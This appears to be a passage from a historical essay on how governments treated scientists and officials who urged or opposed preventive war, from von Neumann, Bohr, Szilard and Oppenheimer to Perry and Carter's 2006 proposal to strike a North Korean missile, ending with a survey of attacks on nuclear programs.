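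Before 1950 the planners had often blurred the two. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had appointed a board to evaluate the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini, chaired by the physicist Karl Compton, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In December 1947 the board reported that offensive measures would be "the only generally effective means of defense". It wanted the country to revise what it counted as aggression, so that American forces could act before an enemy did significant damage. The Joint Chiefs agreed that the president should consider this. When they sent him the report, they bracketed the relevant paragraphs and noted that such a change was a political decision for him.

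Secretary of Defense James Forrestal explained in his covering letter that these passages concerned a proposed law that would define when an attack was beginning and require the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order atomic "retaliation" to prevent it. Calling this "retaliation" avoided saying that the United States would shoot first. Truman did not adopt the idea, and later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

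Von Neumann was not the only scientist associated with such ideas inside the government. Compton, who was at least as respectable, put his name to the board's report, though the board also included generals and admirals and its proposal was narrower than a call to bomb the Soviet Union. This did him no visible harm, and in 1948 he became chairman of the Defense Department's Research and Development Board. People who expressed such views to officials were often telling them what many of them already thought.

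### The adviser's rise

In 1950, the year of the remark, von Neumann began consulting for the group that evaluated weapons for the Joint Chiefs and for the military organization that handled atomic weapons. Within about two years he was also advising the Central Intelligence Agency, the Air Force and the new weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, and serving on the General Advisory Committee of the Atomic Energy Commission. He chaired a panel on nuclear weapons as well.

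His greatest influence was on missiles. The Air Force had wanted an intercontinental missile that could carry a heavy bomb and land within about 1,500 feet of its target, and nobody knew how to build one. At meetings of the Air Force's scientific advisory board, von Neumann and the physicist Edward Teller predicted that by 1960 the United States could make a hydrogen bomb light enough for a rocket. A lighter bomb needs a smaller rocket, and a more powerful bomb can miss by more because the distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy. A bomb a thousand times as powerful does the same damage ten times as far away.

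Colonel Bernard Schriever, who had heard the prediction, went to Princeton in 1953 to confirm it. Trevor Gardner, an Air Force official, then set up a committee under von Neumann. In February 1954 the committee reported that the missile was feasible if the Air Force relaxed its demands and gave the project urgent priority. Von Neumann, Gardner and Schriever made the case to President Eisenhower in person in July 1955, and that September he gave the missile the highest priority of any research program. Atlas, the first of the missiles, passed a full test in 1959.

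Eisenhower had already chosen von Neumann for the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the country's nuclear weapons production. According to Physics Today's *Atomic Energy Commission* (1954), the White House announced the appointment on 23 October 1954. Time described him as a cheerful, portly professor with a passion for cookies and a close friend of Einstein and Oppenheimer.

Von Neumann's friendship with Oppenheimer made his appointment awkward. On 27 April 1954, according to Polenberg's *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (2002), he testified for Oppenheimer at the hearing that ended with the government taking away Oppenheimer's clearance. *Von Neumann's venture into United States politics*, Archive of the Present's online collection of documents about the appointment, describes an October article in which von Neumann said that everyone had cooperated once the president decided to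 build the hydrogen bomb. Von Neumann had worked on that bomb himself, but he defended Oppenheimer, who had advised against the crash program to build it.

A Senate group held the confirmation hearing on 8 March 1955. The headline of The New York Times' *Dr. von Neumann Backed for A.E.C* (1955) reported unanimous approval and a discussion of his support for Oppenheimer. Members also asked about his personal and political connections, according to captions from Archive of the Present. Neither source mentions preventive war, but this is only weak evidence that nobody raised it, since a headline and captions can easily leave something out. The complete record is short enough to check, because the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Confirmation of AEC commissioners, June 1953 to Mar. 1955* (1955) covers several hearings in 61 pages.

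If nobody asked about the remark, it was probably because the senators had never heard it, since Life did not print it until two years later. They also may not have cared, because calling oneself more militaristic than the norm did not disqualify a nominee from overseeing nuclear weapons in 1955. The Air Force and the senators insisted that von Neumann remain chairman of the missile panel, although a new commissioner normally had to give up such posts.

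Von Neumann kept his influence until he died. Doctors found his cancer in 1955, and the following spring he began working from Walter Reed Hospital, where he had a direct telephone line to his office. Eight airmen with top-secret clearance helped him around the clock. The secretary of defense and most of the Air Force's senior officers once gathered in his suite to ask his advice. In 1956 Eisenhower gave him the Medal of Freedom, and the Atomic Energy Commission gave him its Fermi Award, which came with $50,000.

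### Weapons, but not war

Speaking in private must have helped von Neumann avoid Anderson's fate, but the two men differed in other ways too. Anderson held a command that his superiors could take away, and foreigners could mistake his words for American policy. In 1950 von Neumann was a professor with consulting contracts, and the government could not easily replace him. Matthews lost very little even though he had spoken in public, which suggests that powerful friends mattered as well. Anderson's own career is better evidence that discretion helped than the comparison with von Neumann, because Anderson had argued for years for striking first before he lost his post over a newspaper interview.

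Because von Neumann was discreet, his view also had little chance of changing policy. Government papers show that he argued successfully for the hydrogen bomb and the ballistic missile, but no one has found a memorandum in which he urged an attack or a record of a meeting where officials considered one because of him. NSC 68 rejected preventive war in the same year as his remark, and so did Eisenhower, who took his advice on missiles. He may have encouraged generals who already agreed with him, but such conversations leave no record.

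Von Neumann's successful weapons work probably made the preventive war he had talked about less likely. Once the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs on missiles, an attacker could no longer expect to disarm the other side before it retaliated. Von Neumann had predicted that the Soviets would build such missiles, so he must have foreseen this.

In June 1955, three months after the Senate hearing, Fortune published the essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955), which did not call for war. Von Neumann argued that dangerous techniques were too closely tied to useful ones to be banned separately. He recommended "a long sequence of small, correct decisions" rather than a grand solution.

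## Scientists who argued against force

Von Neumann's career flourished after he talked of bombing the Soviet Union, while Urey was investigated for his politics. Interpreting either outcome requires knowing how governments treated scientists who argued against threats, monopolies or new weapons. Niels Bohr, Patrick Blackett, Leo Szilard and J. Robert Oppenheimer all did so between 1944 and 1949, and all four lost some official favor. Szilard only partly fits this group because he had once recommended force himself.

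### Bohr and the enquiries of 1944

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and joined the British scientists working on the Manhattan Project. He wanted Britain and the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb while the three were still allies and before the weapon existed. He thought an offer to share control might look like trust at that point but would look like a threat after a successful test. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he considered very early consultation essential because he understood that openness was out of character for the Soviet government.

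Bohr saw Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. A few days later, in *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944), he described the progress of the American project and warned that the new weapon would change relations between countries. Roosevelt gave him a friendlier hearing in August.

On 18 September the two leaders met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home, and agreed on a short secret note, which Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* reprints. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb, code-named "tube alloys", as a step towards international control. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians." Churchill told his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, that Bohr ought to be confined. The note was so secret that Stimson, the Secretary of War, later had to ask the British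 for a copy. *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)* shows that Churchill sent him one by a trusted officer.

Four days after the Hyde Park meeting, Roosevelt called in Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime science, without telling him why. According to *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944), the president told him that Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and a friend of Bohr's, had come to the White House very worried about what would happen to the project after the war. Roosevelt had apparently pretended not to know what Frankfurter meant.

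The suspicion had little basis. When the Soviet physicist Pyotr Kapitsa invited Bohr to Moscow, Bohr showed the letter to British security officers before he answered it. Colleagues vouched for him, and he continued to visit Los Alamos.

Bush and James Conant, the president of Harvard, had independently concluded that secrecy would not work for long and that scientific exchange would be safer. Nobody ordered enquiries into them. They were American officials reporting to their own superiors, while Bohr was a foreigner who had Russian friends and had gone directly to two heads of government.

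### Blackett's "hot propaganda"

Patrick Blackett was a former British naval officer who pioneered operational research, the use of scientific methods to plan military operations. After the war he sat on the committee that advised the government on atomic energy, where he argued against a British bomb. Prime Minister Clement Attlee dismissed his argument as that of a layman in political and military matters, and Britain went ahead with the bomb.

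In October 1948 Blackett took his case to the public in *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy*. He argued that atomic bombs were not a wholly different kind of weapon from existing ones, so they did not call for a drastic new political arrangement. He therefore had little sympathy for the American control plan and thought the Soviet Union had good reasons to refuse it.

*Russia and the Bomb*, a 1948 review in The Spectator, praised the force and clarity of Blackett's argument but called his book "in essence a defence of the Russian attitude". That December, Lord Cherwell strongly challenged the book in the *Daily Telegraph*, according to *The Atomic Bomb in War*, a newspaper report from London held by Papers Past. In *P.M.S. Blackett*, the American physicist Fowler found Blackett's voice "loud, clear and persuasive" but expected his audience to be already skeptical of scientists'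 advice. Blackett's scientific standing did not suffer, and he won the Nobel Prize in Physics the same year.

Seven months after Blackett's book appeared, the American officers on the Harmon committee came close to its main military claim in a secret report, and nobody accused them of spreading Soviet propaganda. Blackett's critics were more likely offended by his political conclusion, and perhaps by his decision to publish it.

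The government never formally began or ended its exclusion of Blackett from nuclear advice, so its length is hard to establish. The Spectator (1956) recalled that people had regarded the book as "hot propaganda for the Russians" and judged that he had now emerged from "political ignominy," which puts the damage to his reputation at about eight years. By 1956 he had moved from Manchester to Imperial College, London, and was arguing that mutual fear had produced an atomic stalemate, by then a respectable opinion.

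His return to official work took longer. Physics Today's *Blackett Physics War and Politics in the Twentieth Century* notes that in the 1960s he was both president of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, and an adviser to the Ministry of Technology. The ministry was created in 1964, sixteen years after the book, and Blackett's job there was to help modernize industry. His appointment shows that ministers trusted him again, but not that they wanted his opinion on nuclear weapons.

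### Szilard's letter to Stalin

Szilard was in trouble long before he wrote to Stalin. He had conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and drafted the letter from Einstein that alerted Roosevelt to the bomb in 1939, but General Groves disliked him at once. According to the US Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 asking the attorney general to intern Szilard as an "enemy alien" for the rest of the war. The physicist Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, sent a hasty telegram that stopped Groves from sending the letter. Bernstein (1987), in *Leo Szilard*, instead credits Stimson with blocking the plan, and both men may have played a part.

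Szilard's views on Russia can't explain this. He had objected to Groves's rule that scientists should discuss only their own part of the work, and he thought scientists should run the project. On one security form he gave his hobby as "baiting the brass." In June 1943 security officers wanted to stop watching him, but Groves told them to continue "despite the barrenness of the results." After the war, Szilard failed to get a post at the new Argonne National Laboratory, largely because of Groves's influence, and turned to biology.

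By late 1947 Szilard feared that Americans were coming to accept war with Russia as inevitable. That November the broadcaster Holles (1947) told Chicago listeners that some businessmen were talking seriously of war within two or three years, and that other people were arguing for a "preventative" war while only America had the bomb. Still, 62 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll wanted the government to keep seeking an understanding with Russia. On 25 October Szilard had asked Attorney General Tom Clark for permission to write to Stalin. The Logan Act of 1799 makes it a crime for private citizens to deal with a foreign government over its disputes with the United States without authority, but Szilard argued that his letter touched on no specific dispute. Clark did not give permission, so Szilard published the letter in the December issue of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* instead.

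In *To Stalin*, Szilard suggested that the Soviet leader speak to Americans by radio, perhaps once a month, and invite President Truman to address the Soviet people as often. Stalin would gradually set out a complete settlement of the postwar disputes. If Washington wanted one point changed in its favor, he could ask for a change elsewhere in return. Szilard thought that if Americans had a believable alternative, they would press their government to take it. He said he would have written even if the chance of a serious hearing in Russia were less than one in a thousand.

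Supporters and opponents of Truman's foreign policy both asked Szilard why he hadn't written to Truman. The *Bulletin*'s editor expected people to accuse Szilard of pro-Soviet leanings or great naivety, and defended him against both charges. The following year, the Justice Department considered prosecuting him but never did.

Szilard's standing recovered slowly. In May 1960 he and the physicist Eugene Wigner received the Atoms for Peace Prize, worth $37,500 to each. That October he left the New York hospital where he was being treated for cancer to talk with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for two hours. Among other things, they discussed a telephone hot line between the American and Soviet governments. He moved to Washington when Kennedy took office, but Bernstein judges that he had minimal influence there.

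### Did Szilard support preventive war?

The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *History and Strategy*, listed Szilard as a supporter of preventive war. The law professor Jules Lobel later relied on Trachtenberg when he listed Szilard alongside Russell and von Neumann. When the claim appeared in an online article, Gene Dannen, who has researched Szilard for decades, replied that nothing could be further from the truth. Dannen checked Trachtenberg's references and concluded that Trachtenberg had misunderstood what Szilard wrote. The evidence for the claim consists of recollections and a passage from a letter Szilard sent to Bush in January 1944.

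Szilard argued in the letter that the bomb would soon be so powerful that two powers could not both have it and remain at peace unless they joined in a permanent political union. He concluded that governments had "rigidly to control all deposits, if necessary by force." He thought the public would hardly support this unless bombs had been used in the war and people had grasped how destructive they were.

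This is certainly coercive nonproliferation. "All deposits" must include those in the Soviet Union, so a Soviet refusal could have meant war. Russell reasoned similarly a year and a half later. But Szilard did not propose an attack, name an enemy, set a deadline or mention using atomic bombs to seize the mines. In January 1944 the United States had no bomb, and the Soviet Union was its ally.

In a March 1945 memorandum, Szilard thought it "rather unlikely" that the United States and Britain could police the world and stop the manufacture of bomb material everywhere, including Russia. He wanted an agreement with Moscow instead. If a great power later obstructed the inspectors, the others should treat this as tantamount to a declaration of war, but the response he described was to start making bombs again, not to attack. But if a small country tried to build a bomb, he wrote, the great powers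 could intervene at once with ordinary weapons such as tanks and airplanes. He also named preventive war as the greatest danger of an arms race.

Trachtenberg's label is therefore too strong, at least for what Szilard wrote. In 1944 Szilard accepted the use of force to control uranium. Fourteen months later he had given up on using it against Russia, but not against small states. Dannen is right that the letter does not recommend a nuclear first strike, but Szilard was closer to the advocates of coercion than Dannen's flat denial suggests. Szilard's writings can't settle what he may have said to friends, but the recollections would need to be very specific to outweigh his own words from 1945 onward.

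By 1955 he was attacking the idea directly. In a letter The New York Times published as *Action to Prevent War*, he discussed military leaders who seemed to want armed action in the Pacific while American threats could still keep Russia from intervening on a large scale. If one thought it was not too late for preventive war and was willing to devastate China for a generation or two, he wrote, there might be little wrong with their reasoning, "except that they leave God out of their equations." He was objecting to reasoning that ignored the other side's dead, and he also expected the war to spread beyond anyone's control.

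### Oppenheimer's advice and his past

Oppenheimer did not oppose all nuclear weapons. In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission asked his General Advisory Committee whether to begin a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The eight members present unanimously advised against it, but in the same report they recommended many ways to increase the country's supply of other atomic weapons.

In one annex to their report, Oppenheimer, Conant and four others argued that the United States should never make the hydrogen bomb because it might become a weapon of genocide. In the other, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both Nobel laureates in physics, called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." President Truman overruled all eight.

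In December 1953 the commission's general manager, Kenneth Nichols, sent Oppenheimer a list of charges. Almost all concerned his associations with communists, mainly before and during the war, and the last concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer (1954), in *J. R. Oppenheimer to K. D. Nichols*, admitted most of the associations. He had been close to marrying Jean Tatlock, an on-and-off member of the Communist Party, had given money to a strike fund and to committees for the Spanish Republic, and had helped run a teachers' union. He denied ever joining the party.

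The most damaging episode dated from early 1943, when Oppenheimer's friend Haakon Chevalier told him that a chemist named George Eltenton had spoken of passing technical information to Soviet scientists. Oppenheimer said this was terribly wrong, but he waited months to report it and at first kept Chevalier's name and his own out of the story. At the hearing he admitted that he had invented part of what he told the security officers.

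Oppenheimer answered that the commission had asked his committee for advice on the hydrogen bomb and the committee had given it. He said he had never urged anyone not to work on the weapon. He attributed the advice to a belief that a crash program might weaken the United States, and left out the moral argument he had signed.

The hearing board voted two to one against Oppenheimer. It found him loyal, but the majority said that his conduct over the hydrogen bomb was disturbing enough to raise doubts about his future role. The commission upheld the decision four to one on different grounds, citing defects in his character and his associations. The commissioners in the majority denied that his opinions on the weapon had affected their votes.

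That denial is hard to accept in full. When the commission cleared him in 1947, officials already knew about his left-wing past and at least the outline of the Chevalier story. Since then he had made powerful enemies, mainly over the hydrogen bomb, and one of them, Lewis Strauss, had become chairman of the commission.

But the policy dispute alone can't explain the result either. The seven others who gave the same advice kept their clearances, including Fermi and Rabi, who had condemned the bomb in the strongest terms. Rabi succeeded Oppenheimer as the committee's chairman. Most likely, Oppenheimer's enemies acted because of the dispute and used his past against him. In 2022 the Department of Energy annulled the decision because the process had been unfair.

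### What officials punished

| Who and when | Proposal | Public? | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Consult Moscow before the bomb exists | No | Enquiries into his activities |
| Szilard, January 1944 | Control uranium, by force if necessary | No | None known |
| Szilard, 1947 | Stalin should offer Americans a settlement | Yes | Permission refused, prosecution considered |
| Russell, 1947 | Threaten the Soviet Union with war | Yes | Honors and work for the Foreign Office |
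| Blackett, 1948 | Reject the American control plan | Yes | Years outside official favor |
| Oppenheimer, 1949 | No crash program for the hydrogen bomb | No | Loss of clearance in 1954 |
| von Neumann, 1950 | Bomb the Soviet Union | No | Senior appointments |
| General Anderson, 1950 | Bomb Soviet atomic sites | Yes | Removal from command |

Governments' responses had almost no relation to how drastic a proposal was and were better predicted by how far it departed from official policy. Bohr suggested a conversation and Szilard some radio talks, yet both worried governments more than von Neumann did. Bohr's idea of openness led to enquiries in 1944, when the policy was secrecy, but Oppenheimer could build on it without harm in 1946 because the State Department had asked him for a plan of international control.

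Distance from official policy does not fully explain how officials treated these scientists. Von Neumann was also far from official policy, since Truman's government rejected preventive war as firmly as it rejected a settlement on Szilard's lines. The direction of the disagreement mattered too. Officials feared that secrets would reach Moscow, and a man who wanted to bomb Moscow was unlikely to be a spy. Urey was investigated even after he had turned to Western superiority, which suggests that officials also judged scientists by their associations. Anderson is the clearest case of punishment for a call to attack, but he was a serving general speaking to a newspaper in wartime.

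These four are also a poor sample of the scientists who argued against force, since they are remembered partly because of their trouble. The seven who sided with Oppenheimer in 1949 help correct for that bias. Some of the damage to Szilard and Oppenheimer also had nothing to do with their views on the arms race. It came from Groves's dislike of Szilard and from Oppenheimer's lies about Chevalier.

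Official suspicion of these men did not always last, and they rarely lost other scientists' respect because of it. Bohr received the first Atoms for Peace Award in 1957. In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission gave Oppenheimer the Fermi Award, which it had given von Neumann in 1956, but it did not restore Oppenheimer's clearance.

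## William Perry and Ashton Carter on striking North Korea's missile

On 22 June 2006, William Perry and Ashton Carter, then both professors, wrote in the Washington Post that the United States should destroy a North Korean missile on its launch pad unless North Korea stopped preparing to launch it. Perry, who had a doctorate in mathematics, had been President Clinton's secretary of defense from 1994 to 1997. Carter, who had a doctorate in theoretical physics, had served under him as an assistant secretary. President George W. Bush's government declined to strike, and North Korea launched the missile. Carter became secretary of defense in 2015.

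### The plan on Perry's desk

In 1994 American intelligence learned that North Korea was about to move fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon to a plant that could extract their plutonium. The Pentagon prepared to destroy the site with cruise missiles and stealth fighters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Former Defense Secretary William Perry on why we didn’t go to war* (2017), Perry believed the strike would not spread radiation. But he thought North Korea would retaliate against the South and the fighting could engulf the region, and he never recommended the attack to Clinton.

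Instead the two governments made a deal, the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for energy aid. The deal collapsed in 2002 amid evidence that North Korea was cheating. Perry, speaking at the Arms Control Association's *Pathways to a Diplomatic Resolution on North Korea* (2017), estimated that the deal had probably delayed the nuclear program by almost a decade.

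Perry also came away from the crisis with a good opinion of public threats. At its height, Brent Scowcroft, a former national security adviser, and his colleague Arnold Kanter had written in the Washington Post that the United States would remove North Korea's ability to extract plutonium unless inspectors could confirm that it had stopped. Milan's *Op-ed diplomacy* reprints a passage from Perry's memoir saying that the government was not planning such a strike, and that North Korean officials probably mistook Scowcroft for its spokesman. Perry still thought the column had "played a positive role" by making them see what was at stake. North Korea soon invited former president Jimmy Carter to Pyongyang, but Washington was also about to send tens of thousands more troops, so nobody can say how much the column contributed.

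### One missile on its pad

In June 2006 North Korean technicians were reportedly fueling a Taepodong 2 missile, which some experts thought could reach the United States. North Korea had last tested a long-range missile in 1998 and suspended such launches the next year. Carter and Perry (2006), in *If Necessary, Strike and Destroy*, argued that a missile of this type made sense only as a carrier for a nuclear warhead, and that North Korea had acquired enough plutonium for six to eight bombs since 2003. They criticized Bush for turning "preemption" from an option into a dogma and applying it to Iraq, which had posed a smaller threat. But they thought it prudent to intervene before a mortal threat developed. The strike they wanted was preventive, although they and their critics called it pre-emptive.

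Perry and Carter proposed starting with an ultimatum that North Korea drain the missile's fuel and return it to its warehouse. If North Korea refused, an American submarine could fire a cruise missile with an ordinary high-explosive warhead. The Taepodong was several stories high, thin-skinned and full of fuel, so one hit would probably make it explode, and the damage would not spread beyond the launch gantry. A warning would not weaken the attack, because North Korea could not protect such a bulky target, and the launch crew would have time to leave.

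Carter and Perry opposed waiting to shoot the missile down in flight. By the time an interceptor hit the payload, North Korean engineers would have most of the data they wanted and could use it to build many more missiles, then hide them in tunnels. The interceptors in Alaska and California could reach the missile only on certain paths and had a patchy test record. A miss would have weakened whatever deterrent value they had.

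Perry and Carter expected South Korea to "vigorously oppose" the ultimatum. They proposed to go ahead anyway, using only American forces and no South Korean territory, and to tell the North that the South had played no part. North Korea might threaten all-out war, they wrote, but it was unlikely to start one, because Kim Jong Il would know that his regime would not survive it. As a precaution, they recommended that the United States send more aircraft and ships to the region when it issued the ultimatum.

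Carter and Perry's proposal combined a conditional threat with the smallest possible strike. If the forecast was right, the attack would have done so little harm that even a short delay in the missile program might have justified it. But a second Korean war could have killed so many people that even a small chance of one would have outweighed everything else, and Carter and Perry gave no probability for it.

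### The objections

Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, rejected the idea while traveling with the president in Europe. "We think diplomacy is the right answer," he said, according to CBS News' *U.S. Urged To Destroy N. Korea Missile*. At a U.S. House hearing, one speaker called the proposal surprising and noted that former vice president Walter Mondale had endorsed it.

Two Republicans on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, Richard Lugar and Chuck Hagel, called for talks instead. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *U.S. Should Destroy N. Korean Missile — With Diplomacy* (2006) praised them. The center's director, John Isaacs, called suggestions like Perry's "simply irresponsible" and predicted retaliation against American soldiers and South Korean civilians.

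Jack Pritchard, Bush's envoy for negotiations with North Korea until 2003, asked in *Open avenue of dialogue with Pyongyang* whether Kim, seeing American forces gather before an announced airstrike, would believe that only one missile was at risk. The reinforcements that Carter and Perry wanted as a precaution could therefore make war more likely. Pritchard also thought the warning might backfire, because North Korea could bring schoolchildren to watch the launch instead of evacuating the site. It could also take revenge later by giving plutonium to al-Qaida. Pritchard called the proposal egregious, and in the same sentence called Perry "an American treasure whom I admire beyond words."

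In a milder criticism published by the Brookings Institution, *Preemption and North Korea*, O'Hanlon and Mochizuki (2006) called the proposal "provocative and serious" but did not support it. They argued that a missile test was less dangerous than the North's growing stock of plutonium, and that a strike would probably isolate the United States more than North Korea because few governments in the region backed Bush's policy. But they disagreed with Carter and Perry more about the target and timing than about the principle, and were willing to bomb two unfinished reactors that could one day make plutonium for several dozen warheads a year, if Washington first negotiated seriously and won over its allies.

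### After the test failed

North Korea launched the Taepodong on 4 July 2006, and it failed within a minute. Four days later, Carter and Perry answered their critics in *Time* with *The Case for a Preemptive Strike on North Korea's Missiles*. They argued that even a failed test gave the engineers useful data and that North Korea had crossed a line without consequences. They wrote that striking a test missile was the least provocative way to enforce a line, and that "next time it will only be riskier." They advised the US government to destroy any further Taepodong before launch and to seek United Nations trade sanctions.

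Carter and Perry repeated their forecast that the North would not retaliate, since its leaders were "bold, but they are not suicidal." They did not address Pritchard's point about how the reinforcements would look. Their premise also supports the case against a strike, because leaders who cared enough about survival to accept one quietly would hardly fire a nuclear missile at the United States, and ordinary deterrence might have been enough. But Carter and Perry had other fears. They thought North Korea might feel free to bully its neighbors behind a nuclear shield or sell bomb material to terrorists, and they worried about who would get its weapons if the regime collapsed.

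Following the advice to hit every test missile would have committed the United States to a series of strikes, and North Korea could adapt. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006, and by 2017 it was moving its long-range missiles on trucks instead of leaving one large rocket on a launch pad for weeks.

### Two careers

On 4 January 2007, Perry, former secretaries of state George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and former senator Sam Nunn published *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* in the Wall Street Journal, asking the United States to lead the world away from relying on nuclear weapons and eventually to end them as a threat (Shultz, Perry and colleagues, 2007). Two weeks later Perry told a House committee that if China and South Korea would not join in pressing North Korea, the United States should consider destroying a large reactor the North was building. He estimated that the reactor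 could make about ten bombs a year, according to DefenceTalk's *Ex-US defense chief suggests military action against North Korea*.

The two positions are more compatible than they seem. The four men wanted nuclear states to rely less on their weapons partly to keep other countries from acquiring them, and a country building its first arsenal threatened that plan. Perry did not lose his audience over either position. A photograph in a collection of the four men's articles (Shultz, Perry and colleagues 2024) shows them with President Obama in the Oval Office in May 2009. In 2017 the American Academy of Diplomacy gave Perry an award for his contributions to diplomacy.

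North Korea never finished the reactor and went on making bombs with enriched uranium instead, so destroying the reactor would have left that route open.

Obama appointed Carter under secretary of defense in 2009, deputy secretary in 2011 and later secretary of defense. The op-ed resurfaced when Obama nominated him for that last post in December 2014. *Out Cheneying-Cheney* (2014), from the left-wing broadcaster Democracy Now!, compared him unfavorably with Dick Cheney, while Business Insider's *Obama's Secretary Of Defense Nominee Wanted To Bomb North Korea In 2006* suggested that the strike "might have been the right move anyway."

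Senators questioned Carter for about four hours on 4 February 2015. The transcript, Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Consider the Nomination of Hon. Ashton B. Carter* (2015), opens with the Republican chairman, John McCain, praising him. Neither McCain nor the senior Democrat, Jack Reed, mentioned North Korea in his opening statement. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which had condemned the proposal in 2006, reviewed the session in *Some Highlights and Lowlights of Ashton Carter’s Easy Confirmation Hearing* (2015). If anyone raised the op-ed later in the hearing, it did not prevent his confirmation. The Senate confirmed him on 12 February by 93 votes to 5, with all five opposing votes from Republicans. He replaced Chuck Hagel, who had urged talks in 2006.

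### Perry's changing forecast

At a January 2017 briefing transcribed by 38 North (2017), a website about North Korea, Perry said he no longer recommended bombing launch sites, because it was "too dangerous to South Korea." He remembered the op-ed as suggesting that the government "should consider" a strike, which is weaker than what he had written. That April he told the Los Angeles Times that the time for strikes might still come, but that he had "high confidence" North Korea would respond with a destructive conventional attack on the South. By December he had no doubt that it would, and he thought the fighting could grow into a nuclear war with casualties on the scale of a world war.

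By his count, North Korea's arsenal had grown to between 20 and 25 nuclear weapons, which explains why he feared a nuclear war. The larger arsenal does not explain why he had come to expect conventional retaliation, because the North could already shell Seoul in 1994, and he had feared such an attack then. His 2006 forecast differed from his views before and after. He may have thought that Kim would tolerate losing a missile but not a reactor, or that the South's friendlier policy had made an attack on it less likely.

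In 2006 he had been ready to act over their strong objections, but by 2017 he said the United States had no right to attack North Korea without its allies, and that even in 1994 it would have needed the South Korean president's agreement. If talks failed, his first fallback was now to disrupt missile tests, most obviously by shooting the missiles down over international waters, which he had rejected in 2006.

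Carter changed his position less than Perry did. He said on television in April 2017 that he would not rule out military action, according to The Washington Times (2017), but he warned that it would mean a war more violent than any since the Korean War.

### Why it cost them so little

The proposal was more modest than those of the 1940s. It called for a warning and one conventional warhead, and would probably have killed no one, while Russell had been ready for a world war. It was also close to official thinking. Bush had invaded Iraq three years earlier on a similar argument, and his aides objected to the risk of this particular strike. Few people in Washington sympathized with North Korea, so nobody could suspect Perry and Carter of disloyalty the way officials had suspected Bohr and Szilard.

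Like von Neumann, Perry and Carter had no military command to lose, and Hadley could disown their idea in a sentence. Both had also worked on negotiations with North Korea, so it was hard to dismiss them as men who simply liked war. Pritchard's admiration for Perry clearly came from that earlier work.

The op-ed may even have helped Carter. His confirmation in 2015 was up to a Senate with a new Republican majority, and many of its members thought Obama too cautious. Militarist Monitor's critical profile, *Ashton Carter*, quotes a Washington Post report that he seemed likely to be a hard-liner and a counterweight to the administration's doves, which recommended him to most of the senators voting.

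Finally, the United States did not carry out the strike. If it had, and North Korea had shelled Seoul in response, Perry and Carter would probably have had very different careers. They might also have been embarrassed if the missile had launched successfully and people had asked what harm it did, but it failed. Their standing is therefore weak evidence of whether the strike would have worked.

### What strikes on nuclear programs have achieved

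No country has tried Carter and Perry's exact plan, but several have bombed nuclear sites. The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps listed every known attack on a nuclear facility since 1941, along with the cases in which a government seriously considered an attack but decided against it. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen occasions on which attackers struck states without nuclear weapons.

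The statistics are more useful for explaining why states attack than for showing what attacks achieve. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that between 1941 and 2000 states were more likely to strike when they thought the other side might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively. The prospect of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not seem to stop them. The effects of the attacks are hard to measure because a researcher needs to know how fast each program would have advanced without the bombs, and most of the attacks took place during wars that damaged the target in many other ways. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) knew of only two peacetime strikes when they summarized their work in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*: Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

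They concluded that some attacks had slowed the target's program, mainly when its facilities were in one place, the attacker knew their location, and the program depended on foreign suppliers whom an attack could scare off. France, for example, refused to help Iraq's program after Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor.

| Attack | Facilities in one place? | Attackers knew the sites? | What followed |
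|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Yes | Yes | A larger secret program |
| Iraq, 1991 | No | Only some | Inspectors dismantled the program after the war |
| Syria, 2007 | Yes | Yes | No sign of rebuilding |
| Iran, 2025 | No | Not all | Enriched uranium unaccounted for |

Both sides cite Israel's raid on Osirak. Dick Cheney, as secretary of defense, thanked the Israeli pilots in 1991 for making the Gulf War easier. But after the raid Iraq pursued the bomb in secret and with more determination, and by 1991 it was close to being able to build one. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist who defected, told CNN in 2003 that the program had grown from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion. Former colleagues accused Hamza of exaggerating his own role, so the figures are only a rough guide.

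The raid could have given Israel ten more years, or it could have created the danger that the Gulf War then removed. The answer depends on whether Saddam Hussein would have used a French-built reactor for bombs while inspectors were visiting it. A lost war and years of intrusive inspection, not the raid, ended Iraq's effort.

### Iran since June 2025

Fuhrmann and Kreps predicted in 2012 that bombing Iran was unlikely to work because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have hidden some, and had enough experts of its own to rebuild. They also thought an attack fairly unlikely because Israel and Iran had never fought openly. The two countries exchanged missile fire in 2024, so the attack of June 2025 fits their findings.

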